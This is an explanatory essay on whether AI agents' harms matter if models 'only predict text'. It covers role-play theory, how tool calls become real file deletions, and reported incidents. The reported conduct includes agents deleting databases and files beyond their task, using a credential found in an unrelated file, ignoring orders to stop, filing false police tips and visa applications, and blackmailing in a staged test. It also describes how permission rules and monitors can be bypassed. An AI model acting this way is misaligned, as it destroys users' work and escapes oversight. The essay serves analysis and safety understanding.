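# Real effects of AI agents' actions and the "mere prediction" objection

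## The objection, the reply and the rejoinder

In current usage, an AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out some of what the model writes, so its text can change files, send emails or start programs. One user asked Microsoft's coding agent Copilot to rename a directory, but it deleted the directory, including a full day's work, according to one of the 290 public reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

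When an AI agent deletes a directory, some people object that this shows little, because a language model only predicts text or plays whatever part its instructions have set up. The reply is that the directory is gone whatever process produced the command. The rejoinder is that, even so, the process matters, because anyone who wants to know whether the agent will delete another directory, or to prevent it, has to find out why it deleted this one.

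Someone can deny that the model had any motive and still accept that the work is lost, though people often argue as if these positions were incompatible. A columnist on TechCentral.ie takes both positions on a set of agent failures, including one in which an agent deleted its own configuration files on an impersonator's orders. The columnist wants readers to be unsettled, but not by the thought that agents are turning into "little Machiavellis". The positions conflict when someone dismisses the damage because the model was only predicting, or treats the damage as proof of a motive.

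### Prediction, roles and tools

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, given the text so far. It computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. After "The cat sat on the", for example, much of the probability goes to "mat". Ordinary software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the passage is complete. This process is called next-token prediction, and it can produce a recipe or a command to delete a folder.

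Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of human writing. The result is a base model, which continues documents, and this limits its usefulness. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* (2026) gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What's the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, because such lists are common on the internet. If the label "User:" comes before the question and "Assistant:" comes after it, the most likely continuation is an answer. The model is now continuing a script in which the assistant is a character. Role-play means only that the model produces the text that a character of a certain description would plausibly produce. The term does not imply an actor behind the character who knows it is performing.

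Further training then changes the probabilities. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a base model on chats written by people, then hired 40 contractors to rank its responses. It used the rankings as a reward, which made the kinds of response the contractors preferred more probable. The trained model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer estimate what someone on the internet would have written next. The objection that a trained assistant "only predicts text" therefore describes how it produces its output accurately but is rather imprecise about what shaped that output.

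The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the "only" on other grounds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), he argues that prediction is the task that shaped the network, and that we can infer little from it about what goes on inside. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, but a person doing sums is not thinking about reproduction. His best evidence is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a pure case of next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network represents features of the problem as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating the curves. This is good evidence that prediction need not be shallow. It does not establish that the network has goals, and the reply does not depend on this evidence.

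A tool is a program that the model can use, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. The model receives descriptions of the available tools. When it writes a request in the agreed format (a tool call), the software around it, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result. An agent is a language model that uses tools this way in a loop.

### What people mean by the objection

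The "mere prediction" objection can mean at least two different things. One is a claim about what a language model is. Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic holds that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* quotes him in order to disagree. If Harper is right, then "it decided to delete my work" misdescribes what happened, and there is no decision to learn from.

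The other thought concerns evidence and mostly comes up over staged tests. In the best-known of these, a Claude model had access to a fictional company's email system, which held 11 messages in total. It learned that an executive who was having an affair was about to shut it down, and in some runs it attempted blackmail. Sharan Maiya, a researcher who works on training the characters of models, told Understanding AI that he had come to think of conversations as "a huge experiment in narrative coherence". He is not very surprised when an AI does something bad in a story that plainly builds towards it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related complaint by comparison with old attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers never spelled out what more mundane explanation might account for the animals' behaviour. The paper accepts that AI systems could in theory pursue goals that diverge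 from ours, but says researchers must rule out the mundane explanations first.

Maiya's point has force against inferring a disposition to blackmail from a staged blackmail. It has hardly any against the Copilot report, since nobody wrote a story that required the directory to be deleted, and nobody infers a plot from the deletion. Harper's claim, if true, would apply to both cases, but it would only rule out using certain verbs to describe them, and the user still has to redo the day's work.

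### A reply from inside the role-play view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, who hold a strong form of the role-play view, gave the clearest early statement of the reply in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Nature, November 2023). The paper discusses dialogue agents, which are language models that take turns with a user. A hidden prompt opens each conversation in the style of a play and describes the assistant's part, and the model continues as someone of that description would. The part can drift as the conversation goes on. Novels and screenplays in the training text contain many other parts, including the rejected lover and the AI that attacks humans to protect itself, and a suitable conversation will bring out either one. The paper uses this account to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared love to a user and threatened others in February 2023.

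They think that even comparing a chatbot to an actor concedes too much, because an actor settles on a character in advance. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and claims to have thought of an object. At the end the user asks what it was, then has the software generate that last answer again. Sometimes a different object comes out, equally consistent with every earlier answer. The chatbot never settled on one object, and each answer only narrowed the range of candidates. They think the character behind a chatbot's replies is also a range of candidates that narrows as the conversation goes on. They conclude that a base model has no authentic voice to uncover and that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down", so on their view such a system acts, but not on its own behalf.

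The people who hold this view still worry about what chatbots do. They write that, insofar as the role-play can affect the world, through the user or through tools such as email, the distinction between merely playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". Their conclusion extends the point to an agent that can post on social media or access a bank account. They write that someone tricked into sending real money to a real account will find it "little consolation" that the agent was only playing a role. They add that a dialogue agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real human under severe threat.

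Shanahan and colleagues, who defend the role-play view, assert within a few paragraphs both that an AI agent is only playing a role and that the harm it does is real. The reply is therefore compatible with the role-play view, although people usually offer it as a rebuttal. Defenders of role-play can accept the reply if they stop using their view as reassurance.

The paper uses "moot" in connection with trustworthiness, reliability and safety, and nowhere suggests that a system comes to have purposes by playing at having them. The difference between kinds of role still matters for predicting the system, and the paper offers behavioural tests for telling them apart. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers vary widely in meaning when regenerated many times, whereas they barely change if it is playing an honest character with outdated information. A deceptive character may also be consistent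 within one conversation, but it has to tell different people different things. In the paper's example, a crooked car dealer misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, and an investigator can catch him by playing both buyers. So "it was playing a role" is a causal claim that an experiment can support or count against, once somebody says which role.

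The paper states twice that its account is limited to base models, before any training by reward. It calls it "unclear" how far the account still applies after such training, and allows that the distinction between the system that simulates and the characters it simulates might start to break down. The paper retains the role-play vocabulary for trained models anyway, partly because other researchers had found that some training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often, and, in the paper's view, taking that desire literally is no wiser after training than before.

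### What has changed since 2023

Nearly every agent now in use runs on a model with a great deal of further training, so the gap they left open is large. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, try to fill it in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first training and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what users see. Part of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code without being asked go on to express wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This makes sense if the training taught the models what sort of character would write such code. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the wider bad behaviour does not appear.

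They do not claim that the character explains everything. At one end of the range they consider, the network resembles an operating system, and any goals pursued belong to the Assistant running on it. At the other end, the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. One of their experiments does not fit neatly with either view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, that used a coin flip to choose between a probability exercise and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model then continued the message from the point where the coin lands. It wrote the outcome leading to the harmless exercise 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across variants of the experiment, the base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. The trained model was writing the user's lines, so preferences that should belong to the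 Assistant also affected text outside the Assistant's part.

Marks and colleagues also expect that much heavier training by reward will leave more room for goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character. Networks trained from scratch by reward have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human games to imitate. Reward training grew substantially in 2025, and by the end of the year they had not noticed their role-play theory making worse predictions, though they call this an intuitive impression. The theory remains useful, though it may be incomplete. But it has become harder to defend calling a model's behaviour "only a role". A base model might play the villain in one conversation and never again, but if developers train a model to play one part in every session, any flaws in that part will be present every time.

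Tools have changed more than the theory has since the 2023 paper, whose examples were calculators, calendars and websites. Zhong and colleagues write that by 2026 a coding agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and commands on a user's own machine, with all of that user's privileges. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) add that developers are increasingly letting agents make decisions without human input, and mention one that runs an office shop. Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer, rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, he writes that "the exact scenario doesn't matter", because this kind of harassment is now easy and effective however the text came to be written.

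Alexander restated the reply for such systems in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), an essay on a social network whose members are AI agents. He argues that an agent that pretends to write a piece of software, so well that the software compiles and works, has written it. He also imagines a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. Alexander thinks that questions about real causes and real effects "partly dissolve" the distinction between playing a warlord and being one. The distinction surely makes no difference to what happens to the mayor, but it might affect what the man does later, such as whether he goes home when the fair closes. Alexander's own test for real causes also concerns later behavior. He asks whether an agent that complains that it hates working on cryptocurrency sites would pick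 a different kind of project the next day, given the choice.

### Harm, cause and recurrence

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a hypothetical example that supports the rejoinder. A company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs something sturdier and more expensive. The deletion is the same in either case. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the general point that concerning behaviour is not enough to show that a model is misaligned, because confusion can also produce it.

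None of this requires human-like motives. The cause of an agent's action is whatever in the model, its training or its context explains why it made that tool call. A cue in the prompt that casts the agent as a villain would count, so even someone convinced that the agent is role-playing can ask what caused the action.

Whether there was harm, why it happened and whether it will happen again are separate questions. In the Copilot case, checking the user's disk is enough to establish the harm, without any theory of language models. Deletions that look much alike have happened for quite different reasons. The user in that case had asked for a rename. Another user, in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, asked Copilot to delete the files it had created and lost all the project code. On a Windows machine, OpenAI's agent Codex issued a command to remove one folder, but the chain of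 command interpreters misread it and emptied the whole workspace. The risk of another deletion depends on the cause. A better model may be less prone to delete what it should rename, but it offers little protection against software that garbles a correct command after the model has written it.

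## How a predicted string of text becomes a real action

Suppose Ana keeps a website in a folder on her laptop. She asks a coding agent to delete the thumbnails of her photographs so that she can make sharper ones. The thumbnails are in a subfolder of the photos folder, but the agent deletes the whole photos folder, including the originals. The steps below follow the documentation that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for developers.

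### From a description to a deletion

A model can only call a tool that its context describes. The developer therefore writes a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the tool's inputs and their types. Ana's agent has a tool named delete_folder, which takes a path and is described as deleting the folder and everything in it. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's software combines such definitions with the developer's instructions into a system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement and adds that developers pay for the definitions as input tokens. The model never receives the tool's code. If the developer wrote that deleted folders go to the trash, but the code erased them, the model would have only the false description to rely on.

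Given Ana's request, the model writes this, one token at a time:

```
{"id": "call_01", "name": "delete_folder",
 "input": {"path": "/home/ana/site/photos"}}
```

The id lets the software match the result to the call later. The rest is a tool name and a path. Once the model has written "photos", it could close the quotation mark or continue with "/thumbnails", and each continuation has some probability. Whether Ana's originals survive depends on which one the software draws. Both companies offer a strict setting that guarantees a call fits the schema. That would rule out a call with no path, but not one with the wrong path, because the wrong path is still a valid string.

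Nothing has happened to the photographs yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software has to find the call in the model's output and separate the tool's name from its input. Anthropic's system prompt mentions that the software does this with regular expressions, search patterns that programmers also use to pick phone numbers out of a document. Fairly simple text matching is therefore enough to turn a prediction into a command.

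The harness may then check whether to run the call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this check has up to six steps, in this order: the developer's own checking scripts, rules that forbid calls, rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, rules that allow calls, and a function in the developer's program that decides any call still unsettled. Much of this is again text matching. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning "git push" will not catch "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the harness permits. Ana may never be asked to confirm the deletion, because Anthropic provides a mode that automatically approves ordinary delete commands for most folders inside the working directory, where her photos are.

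If the call passes, the harness runs the function behind delete_folder, which sends the operating system a request to remove the folder. The operating system confirms that Ana's account has permission to delete it. Her file manager would send much the same request if she dragged the folder to the trash and emptied the trash. With an email tool, the harness would contact a mail provider instead, and the change would happen on somebody else's computer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer's program never handles the call.

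The function returns a line of text, such as "Deleted 2,314 files". The harness attaches the call's id and sends the line back to the model with the whole conversation so far, because the interface keeps no memory between requests. In Anthropic's format, the result arrives in a message labeled as the user's. The model then continues this longer text, either with another tool call or with a message telling Ana that the thumbnails are gone. The loop continues as long as the model's responses end in tool calls.

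### The same call from different causes

The operating system received a request to remove a folder and removed it. The request did not include the model's reason for writing that path. In terms of probability:

P(effect | call, environment, cause) = P(effect | call, environment)

The call is the exact string that the harness receives. The environment is everything else that affects what happens to that string, including the tool's code, the permission rules, the files on the disk and any person or program that has to approve the call. The cause, as before, is whatever explains why the model wrote this call, and the effect is the resulting change in files, accounts or messages. The equation means that if you already know the call and the environment, also knowing the cause doesn't help you predict the effect.

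The cause can still strongly affect which call the model writes. A model that has confused two folders is more likely to write the wrong path than one that has not, so P(call | environment, cause) varies with the cause. Once the string has reached the harness, the cause has no further effect on what the call does.

Very different causes can easily produce the same call. On some models, including Claude Opus 5, a developer can force the use of a particular tool. Anthropic's software then writes the opening of the model's reply, so the model makes the call without reasoning first. (Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 don't accept this setting.) A developer can also invent the model's earlier turns, as Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* explains, so a call in the record may never have come from a model. If Ana typed the string herself and passed it to the harness, she would lose the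 same photographs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent might overreach while trying to help, or misjudge how much the action will affect. An attacker might have planted instructions in something the agent read. The agent might also be pursuing a goal of its own. Any of these could lead to Ana's call, and blocking the call would save her photographs whatever the reason.

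The equation can also be turned round. If the cause adds nothing about the effect, then the effect adds nothing about the cause, given the same call and environment:

P(cause | call, environment, effect) = P(cause | call, environment)

If the agent wrote the path without having looked inside the folder, the number of files lost is not evidence of why it wrote that path, though Ana might feel that losing 2,314 files calls for a more sinister explanation than losing three. The path itself and anything the agent did beforehand might be evidence.

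All this requires a complete description of the environment, and the easiest thing to leave out is whatever the approver reads. Suppose Ana approves each call after reading the model's explanation of it. A model trying to delete the originals might write a more persuasive explanation than a confused model would, making the same call more likely to run. The equation holds only if the environment includes the explanation. In Anthropic's automated check, a second model approves or blocks calls after receiving the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the second model to make a bad decision.

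If a model emails Ana's passwords to a stranger, the damage depends on who receives them, and the recipient is part of the environment, whatever caused the model to send the email. An attacker who planted the instruction to send it is waiting to use the passwords, so that email does more damage than one that reaches a stranger because the model got one letter of an address wrong. If the mistyped address happened to belong to the attacker, Ana would be just as badly off.

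### Why this holds for one call and not for a session

An agent rarely stops after one call, and the cause can matter again each time the model writes, most clearly when something goes wrong. If a tool fails, the harness returns the error message as the result. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, if a call lacks a required input, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before it apologises. When a person refuses a call in Claude Code and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working.

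Suppose, then, that Ana does see a question, refuses the deletion and comments that her originals are in that folder. If the model had merely confused the two folders, its next call will probably have the right path. If a web page it read earlier contained hidden instructions to destroy the photographs, its next call might run a short script that empties the folder without using delete_folder at all. The first call and the refusal were identical. For a session of two calls, with the starting environment fixed, the probabilities multiply like this:

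P(call₁, result₁, call₂, result₂ | cause) = P(call₁ | cause) × P(result₁ | call₁, env₁) × P(call₂ | call₁, result₁, cause) × P(result₂ | call₂, env₂)

Here env₁ is the environment at the start and env₂ is the environment after the first call. The cause appears in both terms for what the model writes, but not in the terms for what happens next.

Suppose that after the refusal, a confused model tries the script 1% of the time and a hijacked model tries it 60% of the time, and that the script succeeds in 90% of attempts with either model. The chance that Ana loses her photographs is then 0.9% with the confused model and 54% with the hijacked one. The script is equally dangerous in both cases, so the sixtyfold difference in risk comes from how often each model tries it.

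Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real session in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the second attempt. The upload would have failed whatever led Claude to attempt it, but explaining why Claude then chose a public site would require examining the model and its context.

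The harm done by a single command is the same whatever caused the agent to issue it. But the cause does make a difference to the harm done over an afternoon of work, unless the harness allows only one call.

### Test copies and live systems

The same call can do nothing or cause a disaster, depending on the environment it runs in rather than on what produced it. The table shows what Ana's call does in four environments.

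| Where the harness sends the call | What goes missing | Text the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model that plays the file system | Nothing | "Deleted 2,314 files" |
| A copy of the website on an isolated test machine | The copies | "Deleted 2,314 files" |
| Ana's laptop, with a backup elsewhere | The originals, until she restores them | "Deleted 2,314 files" |
| Ana's laptop, without a backup | The originals | "Deleted 2,314 files" |

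In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues tested agents from the GPT-4 period without connecting them to real tools. When an agent wrote a tool call, GPT-4 was given the call and the tool's specification, and wrote a plausible result. The tests covered 311 tools in 36 toolkits, including a terminal, a bank and a smart lock. Seven of the toolkits were for things like traffic control, which had no comparable public interface. In one of the 144 test cases, a user asks the agent to delete some files to free up disk space, without saying which ones. The failures shown in the paper include a command to erase everything on the machine.

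One model predicted a command and another predicted the response to it, so no machine lost a file. In this case, "it was only predicting text" fully describes what happened, and the objection is right that no harm was done. The same command would have wiped the disk if it had been sent to a live terminal with sufficient privileges, and everything inside the model that led up to it would quite possibly have been identical.

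A test copy is a slightly different case, because the operating system on the test machine does delete real files from a real disk. The deletion is harmless because Ana arranged for the originals to be kept, not because of anything about the model or the command.

The returned text is the same in all four rows, so it cannot show the model where its call went. The model may have other clues, or instructions that describe the setting, but these can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that honestly mistakes a shared resource for one used only for testing. An agent may write a command because it wrongly believes it is working on a copy, but the command still affects the real files.

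The same action can also have different effects on different live systems. Programmers "push" code when they upload it to a shared store. Anthropic notes in its account of auto mode that the same push may be routine if the store is private and a leak if it is public. Its automated check now looks up the destination before the push runs, since the command alone may not show which it is. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish when an agent must ask permission from what it can access, and note that limits on files and networks hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. The operating system enforces those limits regardless of where the agent believes it is running.

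### Searle's rainstorm

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He was arguing that a program does not understand anything just by simulating understanding. One form of the "mere prediction" objection extends the comparison to agents. If a language model only simulates an assistant, the argument goes, then the assistant's acts are also simulated and should be as harmless as the simulated storm.

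This confuses simulating an agent with simulating the things it acts on. In Searle's example, the computer simulates both the storm and whatever the storm falls on. In Ana's case, the assistant may be a simulation, but the laptop is not. The right comparison for the storm is the emulator that Ruan and colleagues built, where the files are safe because the disk is simulated. If somebody connected Searle's program to the sprinklers in a lecture hall, so that simulated rain opened real valves, the audience would get wet, although the water still would not be rain.

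An older answer, which does not depend on any wiring, is that simulating some things produces the real thing. Conscious Entities (2014), a blog on the philosophy of mind, discusses an argument that computers could be conscious and accepts its claim that simulation produces no physical realities but does seem to work for abstract things. An earlier post there, *Dancing pixies* (2009), calls rain a loaded example because being made of water is part of what it is to be rain. The best illustration comes from Reichert's *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, which credits it to his colleague Shamil Chandaria. If you simulate the hardware of a pocket calculator on a computer, you can do your sums on the simulation. It gives 144 for twelve times twelve, as the physical calculator does, because simulating the calculation means carrying it out.

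For some acts, a successful simulation on a live system is an instance of the act. Sending an email seems to be one of them. For an email to count as sent, its text has to leave one account on its way to another. If a program imitates a person sending an email, and the email arrives, it is hard to name anything that a genuine sending would have added. Deletion works in much the same way, since a deleted file is one that the file system no longer keeps. Bank transfers probably do too, and they were among the cases that led Shanahan and colleagues to say that role-played actions can have real consequences.

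Reichert is writing about consciousness, and he uses the calculator example to show how little the storm example settles. A simulated calculator does the same calculation as a real one but has none of its plastic or wires. Consciousness might be like the calculation or like the plastic and wires, and Reichert does not take a side. Repeating that simulated storms are dry does not settle the question. Neither does the calculator example, which shows only that some things survive simulation. To find out whether a particular thing does, we still have to ask what makes it the thing it is.

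Whether an AI agent really did something has to be asked separately for each verb. "Deleted", "sent" and "transferred" require only that a certain change took place, which a log can usually establish. "Lied", "stole" and "betrayed" ordinarily also require that the agent believed or wanted certain things. Suppose Ana's agent erases the originals, then emails her client that burglars took the laptop. The mail provider's records prove that the agent sent this false message, but whether it lied depends on whether anything in the agent amounts to knowing the truth and intending to mislead. Comparisons with a calculator or with sprinklers that wet an audience don't settle this, because neither calculating nor wetting someone requires an intention.

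Searle would probably have accepted this. He considered a version of his opponents' case in which a computer inside a robot moves the robot's arms to hammer nails. He replied that the arms add no understanding, but he did not deny that they move. If his argument works, Ana's agent did delete the photographs, but it did not lie to the client, since lying requires understanding.

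## Damage that agents have done

Ana and her photographs are invented, but agents have deleted real people's work in much the same way. The people who lost something wrote most of the public accounts, often within a day or two, before anyone knew what could be recovered.

### A company's live database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

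According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes away from live data. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, which works as a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a short web request containing the operation volumeDelete and the volume's ID. Railway's software required no confirmation, and the production data was gone nine seconds later.

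Crane wrote that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same request deleted them. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway gave its own account a few days later, after it had recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same command and agrees that Railway's systems carried it out at once. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps a further set of backups at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Within a week of the deletion, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent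 from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane agreed the data was back. Crane's post is still the most detailed account of the incident, but the loss it describes was temporary.

The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane complained that any Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers can choose narrower ones, down to a single project and environment, and that this one had the widest access available, though he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Those narrower tokens are restricted by where they work. Apart from the permissions Railway offers to third-party apps, he mentions no token that could edit domains but not delete a volume, which is what Crane would have needed. Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he answered, "Didn't give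 it access, it found it." Nobody disputes the request or the disruption, which Leib says lasted 30 hours.

### Links inside a test copy

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the story as an allegation.

According to a later TechRadar article, *'I broke something'*, the developer gave the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of a set of files used for testing, and the agent began by clearing out the old one.

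The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location on the computer. These pointed to the developer's live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, at roughly 540 a second. Only about 7,300 of those files were meant to be removed.

Programmers usually guard against such losses with Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project. But the cleanup also damaged Git's store on the same computer, so Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not recover their contents. Claude Code's undo feature covers changes made with the agent's editing tools but not files deleted by shell commands, according to *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi. Other Reddit users scolded the developer for keeping no copy elsewhere and suggested recovery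 software. None of the coverage says that the files were recovered.

If the 614 folders had held ordinary copies, the same cleanup would have removed some old test files, and the developer would probably never have mentioned it. The instruction to leave the originals alone was sensible, but it could not protect them from a command that reached them through a folder that looked like part of the copy. The only source for this account is one person's deleted post, so it is less certain than the PocketOS case, which the company that received the command confirmed.

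### A year of lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes. When he came back from lunch, Claude had left a message saying that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a year of class notes, and had not restored them. It said it had also found, but not corrected, a citation to page 485 that should have been to page 484. Claude asked whether he could recover the files from Dropbox. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he recovered everything from Dropbox's version history.

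Baude described the incident on X and posted a screenshot of the agent's message, but the commands that deleted the files are not public. It is also unclear which Claude model he was using, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The evidence for the loss and the recovery is good because Baude could check his own folders, but there is almost no evidence about why the agent deleted the files.

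### What the agents wrote afterwards

All three agents wrote about what they had done. Baude's agent told him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". The developer's agent wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." When Crane asked Cursor why it had deleted the volume, it replied with a list of the rules it had broken, and he called this a confession.

An agent's apology for a deletion is also predicted text. The conversation now includes the result of the deletion and perhaps an angry question, and a model trained as a polite assistant is likely to continue it with an apology that gives reasons. The reasons may be correct, but nothing in this process checks them against whatever led the model to write the earlier command. The model could write the same apology after a deletion with quite a different cause.

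The apologies do contain some useful information. Baude could check the disk to confirm "I deleted your files," but he could not check that the agent had done so "through my own carelessness." Crane's agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which anyone with a full copy of the conversation could confirm. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, but the copy would not show that it had made such a guess. By quoting the rules, the agent showed only that it could produce their wording when asked, not that they had influenced its earlier actions.

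Reporters have sometimes presented these explanations as fact. Tom's Hardware contrasts Baude's case with other deletions, saying that his agent seems to have acted by accident "rather than of its own volition", but the only public evidence for an accident is the agent's message. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* is more careful, and advises readers to be skeptical of the details because some come from the chatbot itself.

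One user raised the "mere prediction" objection about this case in a FreeBSD forum thread that borrows Crane's title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The user wrote that a token-predicting chat model cannot confess, and that you might as well say "my tarot deck confessed to me". That is a fair point about the confession, if confessing means reporting a motive, but the agent also sent the request to Railway, which a tarot deck could not have done. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which carried out the request, also calls the agent a "next word predictor machine", and in the same post he describes how the company recovered the database.

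### Messages that nobody wanted

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an assistant access to her email. The assistant was built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people run on their own machines. It had worked properly on a test account, but when she moved it to her main Gmail account, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her orders to stop, according to 24 Канал's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, a Ukrainian report.

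An agent that sends messages can also affect people who, unlike Yue, never chose to use it. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted made-up information about an unsolved murder through an American police website. It was carrying out test tasks, but the website was real. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, a Romanian report, mentions the case and Anthropic's warning that models given impossible tasks may resort to unintended strategies. Anthropic also disclosed that agents had filed 20 incomplete false visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*.

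Baude could restore his notes, but no backup restores the time that somebody spends reading a false murder tip and checking it.

### The Swedish television season

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to some time in 2027 because the finished edit had been lost, reportedly deleted by an AI agent. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again from the beginning. The newspaper Aftonbladet, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, put the loss at several hundred days of work.

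Anonymous sources told Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had erased the season. According to The Insider, a TV4 spokesman first cited a technical fault and said the channel knew nothing of any AI explanation. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, later said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. That afternoon TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff responsible, not AI.

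Lindqvist's statement is consistent with an agent having deleted the files on somebody's instructions, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that she did not rule out AI altogether. TV4's last statement does rule it out if "not AI" means that no agent issued the command, but it might instead mean that the channel holds a person responsible for letting the agent in. Both sides could have a reason to shift the blame, either from an employee who deleted the season by hand to an agent, or from a company that let an agent run unchecked on its server to an employee.

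TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. An agent often works through the account of the person who started it, as Ana's did, so the server's logs could show an employee's name whether the employee or the agent gave the command. The harness's list of tool calls would be better evidence.

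There is good evidence that the edit is gone, but only a disputed claim about who or what deleted it. Any list of damage by agents that includes this case should mention the dispute. TV4's denial does not prove that no agent was involved.

### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately set out to provoke and observe failures in AI agents. They used OpenClaw to run six agents, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had live email accounts, a Discord chat server, lasting memory and a shell, which let them run any command on their isolated virtual machines. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

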